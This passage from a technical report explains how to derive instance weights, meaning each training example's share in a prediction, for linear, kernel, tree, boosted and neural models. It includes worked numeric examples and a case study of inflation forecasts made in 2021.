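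Searching doesn't always add extra degrees of freedom. The lasso also selects variables, but its degrees of freedom equal the average number it selects. Tibshirani attributes this to the lasso shrinking its coefficients enough to offset the search. Its predictions also change continuously with the targets, so there are no jumps that the derivatives would leave out. A tree's predictions do jump, and fitting a tree means searching over many possible splits, so the best-subset result is probably the better guide to trees, although the size of the effect will vary with the data and the depth of the trees.

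### Treatment effects and a matrix that isn't unique

Distinguishing the final weights from the steps that lead to them resolves the problem with Knaus's requirement of a "unique" matrix. With four people, the first two treated, estimating the treatment's effect by the difference between the two group averages gives the weights (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2). This is the simplest case of the regression in Knaus's footnote about the identity matrix. The formula first subtracts the overall average from everyone's outcome, but skipping this step gives the same estimate, because a constant subtracted from both groups cancels.

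The derivation requires the final weights to be unique. Raising the first treated person's outcome by one raises the estimate by 1/2, whichever matrix the formula contains, so that person's weight is 1/2. Repeating this for each person gives all four weights. The intermediate matrix can also be made unique by requiring it to produce the adjusted outcomes for every possible outcome vector. This rules out the identity matrix, which returns the outcomes unadjusted.

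The same reading justifies Knaus's list of excluded methods, which made no sense when a matrix had to work for only one outcome vector. Logistic regression passes its result through a nonlinear curve, so no fixed matrix can reproduce its predictions for all outcomes. The lasso comes closer because, with the selected variables and the signs of their coefficients fixed, its prediction is a weighted sum of the outcomes plus a constant from the penalty. But no weights can produce that constant when every outcome is zero.

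But on this reading the weights can again depend on the fitted structure, because Knaus explicitly allows them to depend on the outcomes and on random choices made during training. That is how forests and boosted trees qualify, including ones whose settings were tuned on the data. For these, one matrix works for every outcome vector only while the splits and tuned settings stay fixed. Knaus's numerical results hold without stating this restriction, since the weights reproduce the estimate either way. The restriction does matter when economists go on to use the weights to judge an estimate's statistical uncertainty, because existing methods assume that the weights are independent of the outcomes, and Knaus concedes that adaptive weights violate this assumption.

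Knaus suggests that splitting the sample might help. If one half of the data determines the splits and the other half supplies the outcomes to average, the weights on the second half don't depend on that half's outcomes, so the method is a linear smoother given the first half. But outcomes in the first half get a weight of zero even though they shaped every leaf, so it would be wrong to read a zero weight as no influence.

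### What "derived from the mechanism" has to specify

Geertsema and Lu (2023) had the right instinct in requiring that weights come from the model's internal mechanism, but that phrase is too vague to settle a dispute. Two people could both derive weights from the one-split tree, one keeping the split fixed and the other refitting it, and disagree about what happens when y_3 falls to 12. The claim can be checked once we specify what quantity the weight measures and what stays fixed during the measurement.

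The model's predictions don't determine those details. The two-tree forest also predicts 35 at x = 3, but it still predicts 35 when y_3 rises to 34. Even models that make the same predictions at every input can have different weights. For example, suppose a regression has no intercept and one feature, which equals 3 when x is below 2.5 and 7 when x is above it. Least squares on the original four examples gives the feature a coefficient of exactly 5, so the regression predicts 15 below 2.5 and 35 above it, the same as the tree. Yet its weights at x = 3 are about (0.18, 0.18, 0.42, 0.42), and raising y_3 to 34 changes its prediction there to 36.7, while the tree's changes to 37.

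An auditor with unlimited queries to a trained model still couldn't determine its instance weights. The weights depend on the rule that turns training targets into predictions, and two different rules can produce the same function from the observed targets. The auditor would also need the training data and either the fitted structure or the ability to change the targets and recalculate the predictions.

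The quantity needs stating because "how much this example matters" can reasonably mean several things, and these can differ even for a straight line. The line through the four original examples gives the one at x = 3 a weight of 0.3 in its own prediction, but deleting that example doesn't change the line, because the other three also lie on it. Hoaglin and Welsch give the general formula. An example has a weight h in its own prediction that doesn't depend on its target. If the target exceeds that prediction by r, deleting the example lowers the prediction by hr/(1 − h).

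They model the strength of ten wooden beams from specific gravity and moisture content, and the two measures rank the beams differently, though neither ranking is wrong. Beam 4 has the largest weight in its own prediction, 0.604, compared with 0.418 for beam 1. But removing beam 1 from the data shifts its predicted strength by 0.319, while removing beam 4 shifts its own by only 0.256, because beam 1 fits the rest of the data worse.

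Geertsema and Lu hold fixed the splits, the leaves and, if each tree trains on a random sample, the set of examples that contribute to its averages. An example the tree never trained on can fall in the same leaf as the case being predicted, but it doesn't contribute to that leaf's average.

Random choices can also enter without any sampling. Curth and colleagues describe two training examples that a tree could separate equally well in either of two ways, so the software picks one at random. Both trees give each training example a weight of one in its own prediction. But one tree may group a new case with the first example and the other tree may group it with the second, so the weights for the new case are either (1, 0) or (0, 1). *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) studies regressions with at least as many features as training examples, where something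 similar happens. Each training prediction equals its own target, and only predictions for unseen cases draw on several examples. The weights for a new case can therefore be completely undetermined even when the weights for every training case are known, and for the tree they depend on the random seed.

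## Deriving the weights for linear models, kernels and trees

### Least squares, ridge and kernels

Least squares is the easiest case, because the weights come straight out of the formula for its coefficients. Let X be the table of features, with one row per training example and a column of ones for the intercept, and let X′ be the same table with rows and columns swapped. The coefficients are (X′X)⁻¹X′y. A case with features x gets the prediction x(X′X)⁻¹X′y, so everything to the left of y is its list of instance weights:

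w = x(X′X)⁻¹X′

Stacking these lists for all the training examples gives the hat matrix, H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′, which turns y into ŷ. With a single feature, the weights simplify to

w_j = 1/N + (x − x̄)(x_j − x̄) / S

where x̄ is the average of the feature and S is the sum of its squared distances from that average. In the four-example problem, x̄ is 2.5 and S is 5, so the weights at x = 3 are again (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The example at x = 4 gets more weight than the one at x = 3 itself. A straight line gives the most weight to examples far from the center of the data on the same side as the case, not to the examples nearest the case.

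The formula breaks down when there are more features than examples, because X′X then has no inverse. This is the normal situation in macroeconomic forecasting. In slides for a March 2026 talk at the European Central Bank, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list 1,732 predictors and 252 quarters. Ridge regression gets around the problem with a penalty λ on large coefficients. Its weights can take two forms, in which I is the identity matrix:

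w = x(X′X + λI)⁻¹X′ = xX′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹

The two forms are equal because (X′X + λI)X′ and X′(XX′ + λI) both expand to X′XX′ + λX′. The first form requires inverting a matrix with 1,732 rows, and the second requires inverting one with 252.

The second form also has a useful interpretation. The matrix G = XX′ holds a similarity score for every pair of training examples, and the list g = xX′ holds the new case's similarity to each of them. The weights are then

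w = g(G + λI)⁻¹

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues write this as K_j(K + λI)⁻¹, but this report already uses K for the matrix of instance weights. The inverse discounts examples that resemble one another. If λ is 1 and the only training example has a similarity of 1 to itself and to the new case, its weight is 1/2. With two identical copies of that example, each gets 1/3, so their combined weight rises to 2/3 rather than doubling to 1.

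Kernel ridge regression uses the same formula with a different similarity score. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two examples and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ and λ both set to 1, the weights at x = 3 are (0.054, 0.243, 0.463, 0.239). Now the example at x = 3 has the most weight, and its two neighbors have about half as much each. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues warn that the choice of kernel and its settings can matter a lot in samples as short as those in macroeconomics.

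Those kernel weights include an easily forgotten correction for centering the targets. Many programs subtract the average target before fitting and add it back afterward. The average is a weighted sum of the targets, with weight 1/N on each, so it contributes to the weights. The formula alone gives (−0.013, 0.176, 0.396, 0.171), which sums to 0.729, and the correction adds the remaining 0.271, split equally among the four examples. Dividing the targets by their standard deviation needs no correction, because multiplying the prediction by the standard deviation afterward cancels it.

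All these weights are derived for a fixed penalty and bandwidth. Forecasters usually tune both on the data, so changing a target could change the penalty. A ridge regression with a tuned penalty is therefore not strictly a linear smoother.

### Trees and forests

As in the one-split tree, each of the n training examples in a case's leaf has a weight of 1/n, and all the others have zero. In a random forest, each example's weight is the average of its weights in the individual trees.

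In a standard forest, though, each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which is N random draws with replacement from the training data. Some examples appear two or three times and others not at all. Suppose one tree draws the examples at x = 1, 3, 4 and 4 and separates the first from the rest. At x = 3, its leaf contains one copy of the third example and two of the fourth, so the weights are (0, 0, 1/3, 2/3). The tree predicts (30 + 40 + 40)/3 = 36.67, whereas ignoring the repetition would give 35.

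Geertsema and Lu mention this correction in a footnote and leave out the details. *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (2026) gives a formula, which for a new case becomes

w_j = (1/T) Σ c_j(t) / M(t)

T is the number of trees, and the sum runs over the trees in which example j shares a leaf with the case. c_j(t) is the number of times example j was drawn for tree t, and M(t) is the total number of draws in the shared leaf.

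The formula comes from RF-GAP, which *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) introduced for out-of-bag predictions. The out-of-bag prediction for a training example averages only the trees that did not draw it, so the example does not influence its own prediction. The paper proves that RF-GAP weights reproduce this prediction exactly, and the example's own weight is zero by design. In the forest's ordinary prediction for the same example, its own weight is usually positive, so anyone publishing weights for training examples has to state which prediction they explain. New cases don't require this distinction, because no tree has drawn them. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) uses the weights for both kinds of prediction.

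Forests also have an older similarity score, the fraction of trees in which two examples land in the same leaf. *Forest Proximities for Time Series* (2024) notes that using these scores as instance weights gives a biased estimate of the forest's prediction. The score doesn't depend on how many examples are in the leaf. Suppose a forest has two trees, and a new case shares a leaf with two examples in the first and with ten different examples in the second. All twelve have the same score, 1/2, but their actual weights in the forest's prediction are 0.25 for each of the two and 0.05 for each of the ten.

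### Boosted trees

Boosting is harder because each tree averages the errors left by the model so far. Those errors depend on earlier predictions, which depend on all the targets.

Geertsema and Lu handle this by tracking the whole matrix of weights. Let W_t be the matrix that replaces every number in a list with the average for its leaf in tree t. The model starts from the average target, and each tree then updates the predictions:

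ŷ_t = ŷ_(t−1) + λW_t(y − ŷ_(t−1))

Here λ is the learning rate, the fraction of each tree's output that the model adds. (It has nothing to do with the ridge penalty, which happens to share the letter.) If the predictions so far are K_(t−1)y, the errors are (I − K_(t−1))y. Substituting both into the update and collecting everything that multiplies y gives

K_t = K_(t−1) + λW_t(I − K_(t−1))

The starting matrix K_0 has 1/N in every position.

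We use the same four examples again, with a learning rate of 0.5 and two trees. The first tree has the leaves {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the second has {1} and {2, 3, 4}. The table tracks the weights in the prediction for the third example.

| Stage | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average target | 12/48 | 12/48 | 12/48 | 12/48 | 25 |
| After the first tree | 6/48 | 6/48 | 18/48 | 18/48 | 30 |
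| After the second tree | 1/48 | 9/48 | 19/48 | 19/48 | 31.67 |

The initial errors are −15, −5, 5 and 15. In the first tree, the leaf {3, 4} averages 10, and the model adds half of that. The errors are then −10, 0, 0 and 10, so the leaf {2, 3, 4} in the second tree averages 3.33, and the model adds 1.67.

The weights change in the same way. An error is a target minus a prediction, so its weights are the target's weights minus the prediction's. Over the leaf {2, 3, 4}, the targets' weights average (0, 16, 16, 16)/48 and the current predictions' weights average (10, 10, 14, 14)/48. Half the difference is (−5, 3, 1, 1)/48, and adding it to the second row of the table gives the third.

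We can check the third target's weight of 19/48 by raising that target from 30 to 34. The weight implies a new prediction of 33.25, and running both trees again with the same leaves gives the same value.

The second tree could also have separated the fourth example from the other three, since that split reduces the squared error by the same amount. The weights would then have been (7, 7, 21, 13)/48 and the prediction 28.33.

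The second tree lowers the first example's weight from 6/48 to 1/48, even though that example isn't in the leaf, because a higher first target would have raised the earlier predictions for the other three examples. Their errors would have been smaller, and the second tree would have added less. This effect makes the weight negative at learning rates above about 0.55, and at a learning rate of 1 the weight is −1/6. In practice learning rates are much lower. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues find that the negative weights in their boosted forecasts are too small to matter.

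The weights in each row still sum to one. This is true of K_0, and if it is true of K_(t−1), then the rows of I − K_(t−1) sum to zero, so the next tree can only move weight from some examples to others. Curth and colleagues give an equivalent recursion for a model that starts from zero. With that starting point, the same two trees produce the weights (−1, 3, 8, 8)/24, which sum to 0.75, and a prediction of 25.42.

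The next table compares the models at x = 3. All of them use the same four examples.

| Model | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | Prediction | What stays fixed besides the features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 30.00 | Nothing |
| Ridge, penalty of 5 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.325 | 27.50 | Penalty |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.054 | 0.243 | 0.463 | 0.239 | 28.87 | Penalty and bandwidth |
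| One-split tree | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 35.00 | Split |
| Two boosted trees | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 31.67 | Splits and learning rate |

### Finding one set of weights without the whole matrix

The recursion calculates the weights for every training example's prediction, which is wasteful when only one prediction needs explaining. For a million examples, the weight matrix alone would take up 8 terabytes.

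Running the recursion on a single list of numbers takes little compute, but it produces a column of the matrix, which shows how one target affects all the predictions. Explaining one prediction requires a row, which shows how all the targets affect it. The matrix generally isn't symmetric, so an example's row and column differ. In the two-tree example, the first target has a weight of 13/48 in the second example's prediction, while the second target has a weight of 9/48 in the first example's prediction.

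Geertsema and Lu get a row by going through the trees in reverse. Each step rewrites the prediction as a combination of targets and the predictions from one tree earlier. For the third example, undoing the second tree gives

ŷ_3 = (y_2 + y_3 + y_4)/6 + (−p_2 + 5p_3 − p_4)/6

where p_2, p_3 and p_4 are the predictions after the first tree, 20, 30 and 30. The first part is 15 and the second 16.67, which add up to 31.67. Undoing the first tree turns more of the expression into targets. At that point the targets have coefficients of (−1, 3, 8, 8)/24, the same weights as in the model that starts from zero. All that remains is 0.25 times the average target. Dividing that 0.25 equally among the four examples gives (1, 9, 19, 19)/48 again.

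In code, the method keeps two lists, one for the coefficients on the targets and one for the coefficients on the earlier predictions. For each tree, it averages the second list within the leaves, multiplies by the learning rate, adds the result to the first list and subtracts it from the second. When every tree trains on all the data, the method needs only the learning rate and a record of which leaf each example fell into. For a new case, the method changes slightly and also uses the leaves that case falls into.

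Each tree requires one pass through the examples, so the running time is proportional to the number of trees times the number of examples. Geertsema and Lu timed the method on synthetic data with 100 trees, using a 24-core desktop processor.

| Training examples | Whole matrix | Ten predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.62 seconds | 0.0087 seconds |
| 10,000 | 66.1 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
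| 30,000 | 542 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | not computed | 11.8 seconds |
| 10,000,000 | not computed | 121 seconds |

On 20 real data sets of 252 to 10,000 examples, explaining ten predictions took at most 0.15 seconds. Computing time is therefore no reason to use approximate weights when a boosted model has exact ones.

### Boosted models that have no exact weights

The derivation works only if every step multiplies the targets by fixed numbers and adds the results. Some common settings break this rule.

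An L1 penalty on the leaves moves each leaf's output toward zero by a set amount and replaces small outputs with exactly zero. Suppose the first tree's average error in the leaf {3, 4} is 10 and the penalty subtracts 2.5, giving an output of 7.5. If all four targets double, the average error doubles to 20, but the output becomes 17.5 rather than 15. A weighted sum of the targets would have doubled, so this model has no exact weights. An L2 penalty only divides the sum of the errors in a leaf by a larger number, so the recursion still works with W_t adjusted to match.

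Whether exact weights exist also depends on the loss function. With squared error, each tree fits the errors themselves. With absolute error, it fits only their signs, so raising the fourth target from 40 to 400 leaves its sign at +1. Quantile loss also depends on which side of the prediction a target lies. Huber loss uses the actual error when it is small and little more than the sign when it is large. People choose absolute or Huber loss so that an outlier's influence on the model stops growing with its distance, whereas with a fixed instance weight the influence would keep growing in proportion. Log-loss, the usual loss for boosted classifiers, also rules out exact weights, for a reason related to its starting value.

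### What to check in the software

Row subsampling is the setting most likely to cause trouble. Many boosting programs can train each tree on a random part of the data, and exact weights then require knowing which examples each tree used. LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, doesn't provide that information, so Geertsema and Lu's code runs only when bagging_fraction is 1.0, the default for standard boosting in LightGBM. LightGBM's leaf penalties are zero by default, so they cause no problem either.

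If the second tree in the example had been trained without the second training example, its leaf would have averaged the errors 0 and 10, and the model would have predicted 32.5. Code written for trees that are all trained on every example would still return the weights (1, 9, 19, 19)/48, which give a prediction of 31.67.

Two tests together catch most problems. The first runs the recursion forward on the real targets and compares the results with the model's own predictions. A mismatch points to subsampling, a leaf penalty, a different starting value or the wrong number of trees, which can happen if training stopped early. The second test runs the recursion forward on random targets and compares one of the results with the weighted sum from the backward pass, which catches errors in the backward pass code. The second test isn't enough alone, because if the trees used subsampling, both calculations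 would rest on the same wrong assumption and still agree.

Subsampling also affects published weights. In their forecasting study, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use cross-validation to choose the fraction of observations that each boosted tree samples. The AXIL weights for that model are exact only if that fraction was one or the calculation used the actual samples. Their random forest trains each tree on 75% of the data, in blocks of eight quarters, so each tree's leaf averages must include only the quarters that tree sampled.

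### Forecasts of the 2021 inflation rise

In early 2021, economists disagreed about whether rising inflation in the United States would soon fade. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compare inflation forecasts from seven models trained on quarterly data from 1961 through 2019. Actual inflation was 4% in the first quarter of 2021, compared with an average of 3.6% over the training period. The models placed their weights on quite different decades.

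| Model | Periods with high weight | Forecast for early 2021 | Sum of negative weights | Error, 2021–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge regression | 2010s | Close to 2% | −4.88 | 1.45 |
| Boosted trees | Accounts differ | Accounts differ | 0 | 0.99 |
| Kernel ridge | Both inflation surges of the 1970s | Above 4% | −2.61 | 0.97 |
| Hemisphere network | Second surge of the 1970s, and the years after 2009 | Elevated | −0.34 | 0.90 |

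The hemisphere network is a neural network whose structure follows an economic theory of inflation. Its weights on the training examples come from its last layer. The errors are relative to that of a simple forecast from inflation's own recent values, which has an error of 1.

The accounts of the boosted model conflict. The detailed discussion in the 2024 paper puts the model's forecast at about the 3.6% average and describes the weight as spread fairly evenly over the training period. The paper's introduction instead lists boosting among the models that forecast just over 2% because of similarities to the years before the pandemic, and the 2026 slides also describe the weight as mostly on those years. According to the paper's figures, the top 5% of quarters had 18% of the weight, which is more than an even spread would give them but far less than the 49% that the top 5% had in the forecast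 for the third quarter of 2020.

For ridge regression, even a correct list of the top periods leaves out most of the calculation. The weights sum to one and the negative ones sum to −4.88, so the positive ones sum to 5.88. Large positive and negative contributions cancel to give the forecast of about 2%. Saying that the model "drew on the 2010s" describes the net effect of hundreds of weights, most of which are on periods outside that decade. Such a statement is safer for trees, whose weights are almost never negative.

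By the second quarter of 2022, when inflation peaked, most of the models put high weights on the 1970s. The boosted model's weights were highest for the third quarter of 1973 and the last quarter of 1978, around the start of the two oil crises. Kernel ridge regression put its highest weights on quarters one to two years after those dates. Ridge regression still gave the 1970s little weight and largely missed the surge.

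The models that drew on the 1970s in early 2021 went on to forecast better than ridge regression. The weights would have shown an analyst at the time which models relied on a parallel with the 1970s, but not whether the parallel was sound. Two quarters earlier, the parallel with 2008 had been misleading. The analyst has to judge each parallel using knowledge from outside the model.

An accurate forecast doesn't show which historical parallel was right either. The boosted model's forecast of falling prices for the second quarter of 2020 was very close, and its weights were mostly on late 2008, early 2009 and the first quarter of 2015. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues connect the 2015 quarter with Europe's debt crisis. But a collapse in oil prices was pulling down American inflation in that same quarter, so the weight on it is consistent with either explanation.

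Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also plot a running total of each quarter's contribution, minus what equal weights would give. A line in these plots can be flat even where the weights are high. In their forecasts of economic growth for late 2009, the weights are high on past recoveries, but the lines are flat because growth in those quarters was close to average.

In forecasting, past targets often also serve as features. For example, inflation in early 1979 is the training target for that quarter and a predictor for later quarters. The weight on that quarter covers only the figure's role as a target. If a statistical agency revised the figure, the forecast would also change through the predictors, so the weight would not give the full effect.

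### Separating linear and tree weights in LGB+

The 2026 model LGB+ adds linear terms to boosted trees. Its alternating version follows each block of trees with a small one-variable regression on the remaining errors. The regression's fitted values are a fixed matrix, called the hat matrix, times those errors, so the regression can enter the AXIL recursion in the same place as a tree, with the hat matrix replacing W_t.

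For example, we can replace the second tree in the four-example problem with half of a least-squares line fitted to the errors −10, 0, 0 and 10. This adds 1.5 to the third example's prediction, bringing it to 31.5, and changes its weights by (−0.05, 0, 0, 0.05). Adding up such changes separately for the lines and the trees splits every instance weight into a linear part and a tree part.

Goulet Coulombe uses this split to show how each historical period enters a forecast. In the unemployment forecast for the second quarter of 2009, the large weight on the preceding year is mostly linear, as in a simple rule that rising unemployment tends to keep rising. The weight on 1974–75 comes from both parts. In the housing forecast for late 2022, the weight on the second quarter of 2022 (0.043) comes mainly from the trees, and the weight on the first quarter of 1981 (0.032) comes almost entirely from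 the linear terms.

Goulet Coulombe cautions that the split is only indicative, because trees can also approximate a straight line. A relationship that shows up in the tree part isn't necessarily nonlinear.

A third forecast is for the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates at the end of 2024, when the Federal Reserve had begun cutting rates. The model predicted a change of 0.72, and the actual change was 0.93. The two four-quarter periods with the most weight both begin in 1981. Their weights are 0.154 and 0.152, and come mostly from the trees. The periods have three of their four quarters in common, so adding the two figures would count most of that weight twice.

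These weights explain only the alternating version. In the other version, a tree and a linear term compete at every step, and Goulet Coulombe has not yet implemented the weights for it. This hardly matters for unemployment one quarter ahead, because the two versions were almost equally accurate before the pandemic, with errors of 0.68 and 0.67 relative to a simple benchmark. For the interest-rate gap since 2021, the competing version's error is 0.80 and the alternating version's is 0.98. The parallels with 1981 therefore come from a model that barely beats the benchmark, and the more accurate version may rely on different quarters.

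## Deriving weights for neural networks and classifiers

### Why boosted classifiers have no exact weights

A boosted yes-or-no classifier usually trains with log-loss on labels of 1 and 0. Its raw score starts at the log-odds of the labels, log(m/(N − m)), where m of the N training labels are 1. Each tree adds to this score, and the sigmoid function turns the total into a probability.

No fixed weights can reproduce the starting value, as Geertsema and Lu prove by counting ones. Take four examples. If exactly one of them has a label of 1, the log-odds are log(1/3), or −1.10, whichever example it is, so all four weights would have to be −1.10. With three ones, those weights would give −3.30, but the actual log-odds are log 3, or 1.10. The argument works for any data set with at least three examples and both labels present. (With two examples, the only mix is one of each. The log-odds are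 then zero, and weights of zero are correct.)

Adding a constant to the weighted sum would fix the problem for four examples, but not for larger data sets. With four examples, the log-odds are equally spaced, at −1.10, 0 and 1.10 when one, two or three of the examples are ones. With five, the steps between successive log-odds are unequal, at 0.98, 0.81 and 0.98.

In the simplest version of the algorithm, the raw score before the first tree isn't a weighted sum of the labels. The first tree adds a weighted sum to it, so the raw score after one tree still isn't a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't rule out that later trees exactly cancel the part that isn't a weighted sum, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

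The sigmoid that converts raw scores to probabilities doesn't always preserve the nonlinearity, although Geertsema and Lu argue that it does. When no tree contributes, it turns the starting log-odds back into m/N, the share of ones, which is a weighted sum of the labels. They therefore exclude this case, and a small calculation supports their conclusion when a tree does contribute. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the leaves {1, 2} and {3, 4}, a single 1 on either the first or the second example gives a probability of 0.227 at x = 3. With ones on both, exact weights would give 0.455, but the model gives 0.438.

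Forests avoid the problem because each tree's probability is the share of ones in a leaf. That share is an average of labels, so the regression weights apply unchanged, and the forest's probability is the total weight on examples with a label of 1. In the study by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, a forest gave a probability of nearly 70% for a US recession, based on conditions in 2024, so nearly 70% of its weight was on past months that led to a recession. Exact weights exist only if the forest averages its trees' probabilities. If each tree instead casts one vote for the majority label, a leaf with 51% ones counts as much as a leaf with 99%.

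Someone who needs a boosted classifier with exact weights could train it on the 0 and 1 labels with squared error, but some of its predicted probabilities may then be below 0 or above 1.

### Why ordinary networks have no exact weights

In a neural network, the layers multiply one another, and training changes all of them. In a network with one hidden unit, for example, the first layer multiplies the input x by a number a, an activation called ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and the last layer multiplies by b. When x and a are positive, the prediction is abx.

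Suppose the network trains on one example, with x = 1 and target y. It starts from a = b = 1 and takes a single gradient-descent step of size 0.1 on half the squared error. Both a and b become 0.9 + 0.1y, so the prediction is (0.9 + 0.1y)². For targets of 0, 1 and 2, the predictions are 0.81, 1 and 1.21. A weighted sum of the targets would be 0 for a target of 0 and would rise in equal steps.

Geertsema and Lu's general proof uses the same idea. With squared error, the first step changes each parameter by an amount that depends linearly on the target. The effect of that change then either passes through a curved activation, such as the sigmoid, or is multiplied by a second layer that also depends on the target, giving a product that contains the target squared.

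They call the networks that their proof covers "ordinary neural networks". These are feed-forward networks trained by gradient descent on squared error that meet three conditions for at least one training target and one prediction:

1. Changing the target changes the first update of a hidden layer that feeds the prediction.
2. The path to the prediction contains a curved activation, or at least two layers whose first updates depend on the target.
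3. Later training steps don't cancel the resulting curvature, so the final prediction isn't a straight-line function of the target.

The impossibility follows from the third condition alone, because a weighted sum is a straight-line function of each target. The first two conditions explain why we should expect the third to hold, but they don't guarantee it. For instance, if the one-unit network keeps training until it fits its example, its prediction is exactly y for targets of 1, 2 or 3, so a weight of 1 reproduces it.

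More generally, a network that fits every possible set of training targets perfectly has exact weights for its training predictions. As in regressions with more features than examples, those weights give no information about new cases. The other exception is a network that is a linear smoother because its hidden layers never learn from the targets. For example, the hidden layers may stay at random values while least squares or ridge regression fits the last layer.

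### Using derivatives instead

A network without exact weights can still respond smoothly to its targets. The target-response Jacobian, J, measures that response through the whole of training. If training finds the minimum of a smooth loss, Geertsema and Lu's formula gives the derivatives in J without retraining:

J = −GH⁻¹C

G contains the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the parameters. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. C describes how the slope of the loss in each parameter changes with each target. (These are not the similarity matrix G and hat matrix H from linear regression.)

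The formula holds because the slope of the loss is zero at the minimum. Moving the targets by a small amount dy changes the slope by C dy. The parameters must then move by an amount dθ that returns the slope to zero, so H dθ + C dy = 0, which gives dθ = −H⁻¹C dy. Multiplying by G converts the change in parameters into a change in predictions. For ridge regression, G is x, H is X′X + λI and C is −X′, so the formula gives the usual ridge weights.

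The one-unit network shows how the Jacobian differs from exact weights. This time, it is trained to minimize half the squared error plus a penalty of (a² + b²)/2. With a target of 3, training ends at a = b = √2, and the prediction is 2. G is then (√2, √2), both entries of C are −√2, and H has 3 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so J is 1. Retraining with a target of 3.3 does raise the prediction by 0.3.

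But multiplying the target by this derivative gives 3, while the prediction is 2. The Jacobian measures how the prediction responds to a change in the targets, but it doesn't divide the prediction among the training examples. It can also be inaccurate for large changes. If the target falls to 0.5, the derivative implies a prediction of −0.5, whereas the retrained network predicts 0. In this network the derivative stays correct until the target falls to 1, but in most networks the error starts as soon as the target changes.

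The formula also requires H to be positive definite, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction around the minimum. Networks whose training is stopped early are not at a minimum. Size is another obstacle, because a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Geertsema and Lu leave open how accurate the approximation is for general models and how to compute it efficiently at scale.

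For classifiers, the idea of a small change to a label is awkward. We can calculate the effect of raising a label from 0 to 0.01, but a real correction changes it from 0 to 1.

### Freezing everything except the last layer

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues avoid using the Hessian of the whole network by treating the trained network as a source of features. Most networks for regression end in a linear layer, which multiplies the outputs of the last hidden layer by coefficients and adds the results. If the earlier layers are frozen, fitting this last layer is a linear regression. The weights for a forecast are therefore the ridge weights, with the outputs of the last hidden layer in place of the original predictors.

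In the one-unit network, this means holding a at √2. The last layer then has one coefficient to fit, and its prediction is always two thirds of the target. The weight is therefore 2/3, which reproduces the prediction of 2 exactly. If the target rises to 3.3, the weight implies a prediction of 2.2, but full retraining gives 2.3 because a also changes.

A real network's last layer usually isn't the result of a ridge regression. If training ran until the loss could fall no further, the layer would be a least-squares fit. In practice, forecasters stop training early, use small random batches of data and switch off some neurons at random. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues cite research showing that early stopping has nearly the same effect on a linear model as a ridge penalty. They search for the penalty that brings the ridge forecasts closest to the network's own, which takes less than two seconds,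 and report that the replication is always more than 99% accurate.

This is better evidence than a set of weights that reproduces one forecast, because the analyst can adjust only the penalty, and the same penalty has to work for many forecasts. But the match is for the targets the network trained on, so it doesn't show that the weights correctly predict the effect of changing a target, even with the earlier layers frozen. A direct test would change one target, repeat the original training for the last layer only, and compare the new forecasts with those the weights predict.

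Their standard network has three hidden layers of 400 neurons each, and they average the weights from 30 training runs. The inflation sample has only 235 quarters, so the last layer has more coefficients than targets. Many settings of that layer could fit the history equally well but forecast differently, so matching the forecasts outside the training period matters.

Freezing the hidden layers is similar to keeping a tree's splits fixed, because the layers and the splits both depend on the targets. However, we can read a tree's splits, while the last-layer weights show only that the network treats two quarters as alike, not what its 400 neurons measure.

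The same shortcut doesn't work reliably for boosted trees, although their predictions are also sums of learned features. Boosting doesn't ensure that the combination resembles a single regression on all the trees' outputs. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that the shortcut was sometimes satisfactory, but less precise than the exact weights.

### Representer points

Classifiers trained with log-loss don't have last-layer ridge weights, because no formula separates their labels from their features. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, offer a different sum, which works for both regression and classification. It decomposes the network's raw output, before the final activation:

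output = α_1 (f_1·f) + α_2 (f_2·f) + … + α_N (f_N·f)

Here f is the last hidden layer for the new case, and f_j is the same layer for training example j. The product f_j·f measures how similar the two cases are, and α_j is example j's coefficient. The coefficients multiply similarities rather than training targets, so a target affects the sum only through its influence on the coefficients and the learned features.

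The proof needs a penalty on the last layer's coefficients, λ times the sum of their squares, with λ above zero. At a stationary point, where the slope of the training objective is zero, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the average pull of the examples. For an output that is linear in f, each example pulls the last layer in the direction of its own features f_j. The last layer must therefore equal the sum of α_j f_j, with

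α_j = −(1/2λN) × the slope of example j's loss with respect to its own output

Multiplying by f gives the decomposition.

Training rarely ends exactly at a stationary point, so Yeh and colleagues recommend finishing with a more precise optimizer, which can adjust the last layer alone. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, suggests that this dependence on a particular setup could make representer points an intrinsic method, one that is part of the model's design.

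With squared error, each coefficient is proportional to the example's target minus its prediction. These coefficients can give a very different account of a prediction from instance weights. Suppose the last layer has a single feature, which equals 1 for two training examples with targets of 10 and 40. A ridge penalty of 1 gives the last layer a coefficient of 50/3, so the prediction for a new case with the same feature value is 16.67.

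| Example | Instance weight × target | Representer coefficient × similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target of 10 | 1/3 × 10 = 3.33 | −6.67 × 1 = −6.67 |
| Target of 40 | 1/3 × 40 = 13.33 | 23.33 × 1 = 23.33 |
| Total | 16.67 | 16.67 |

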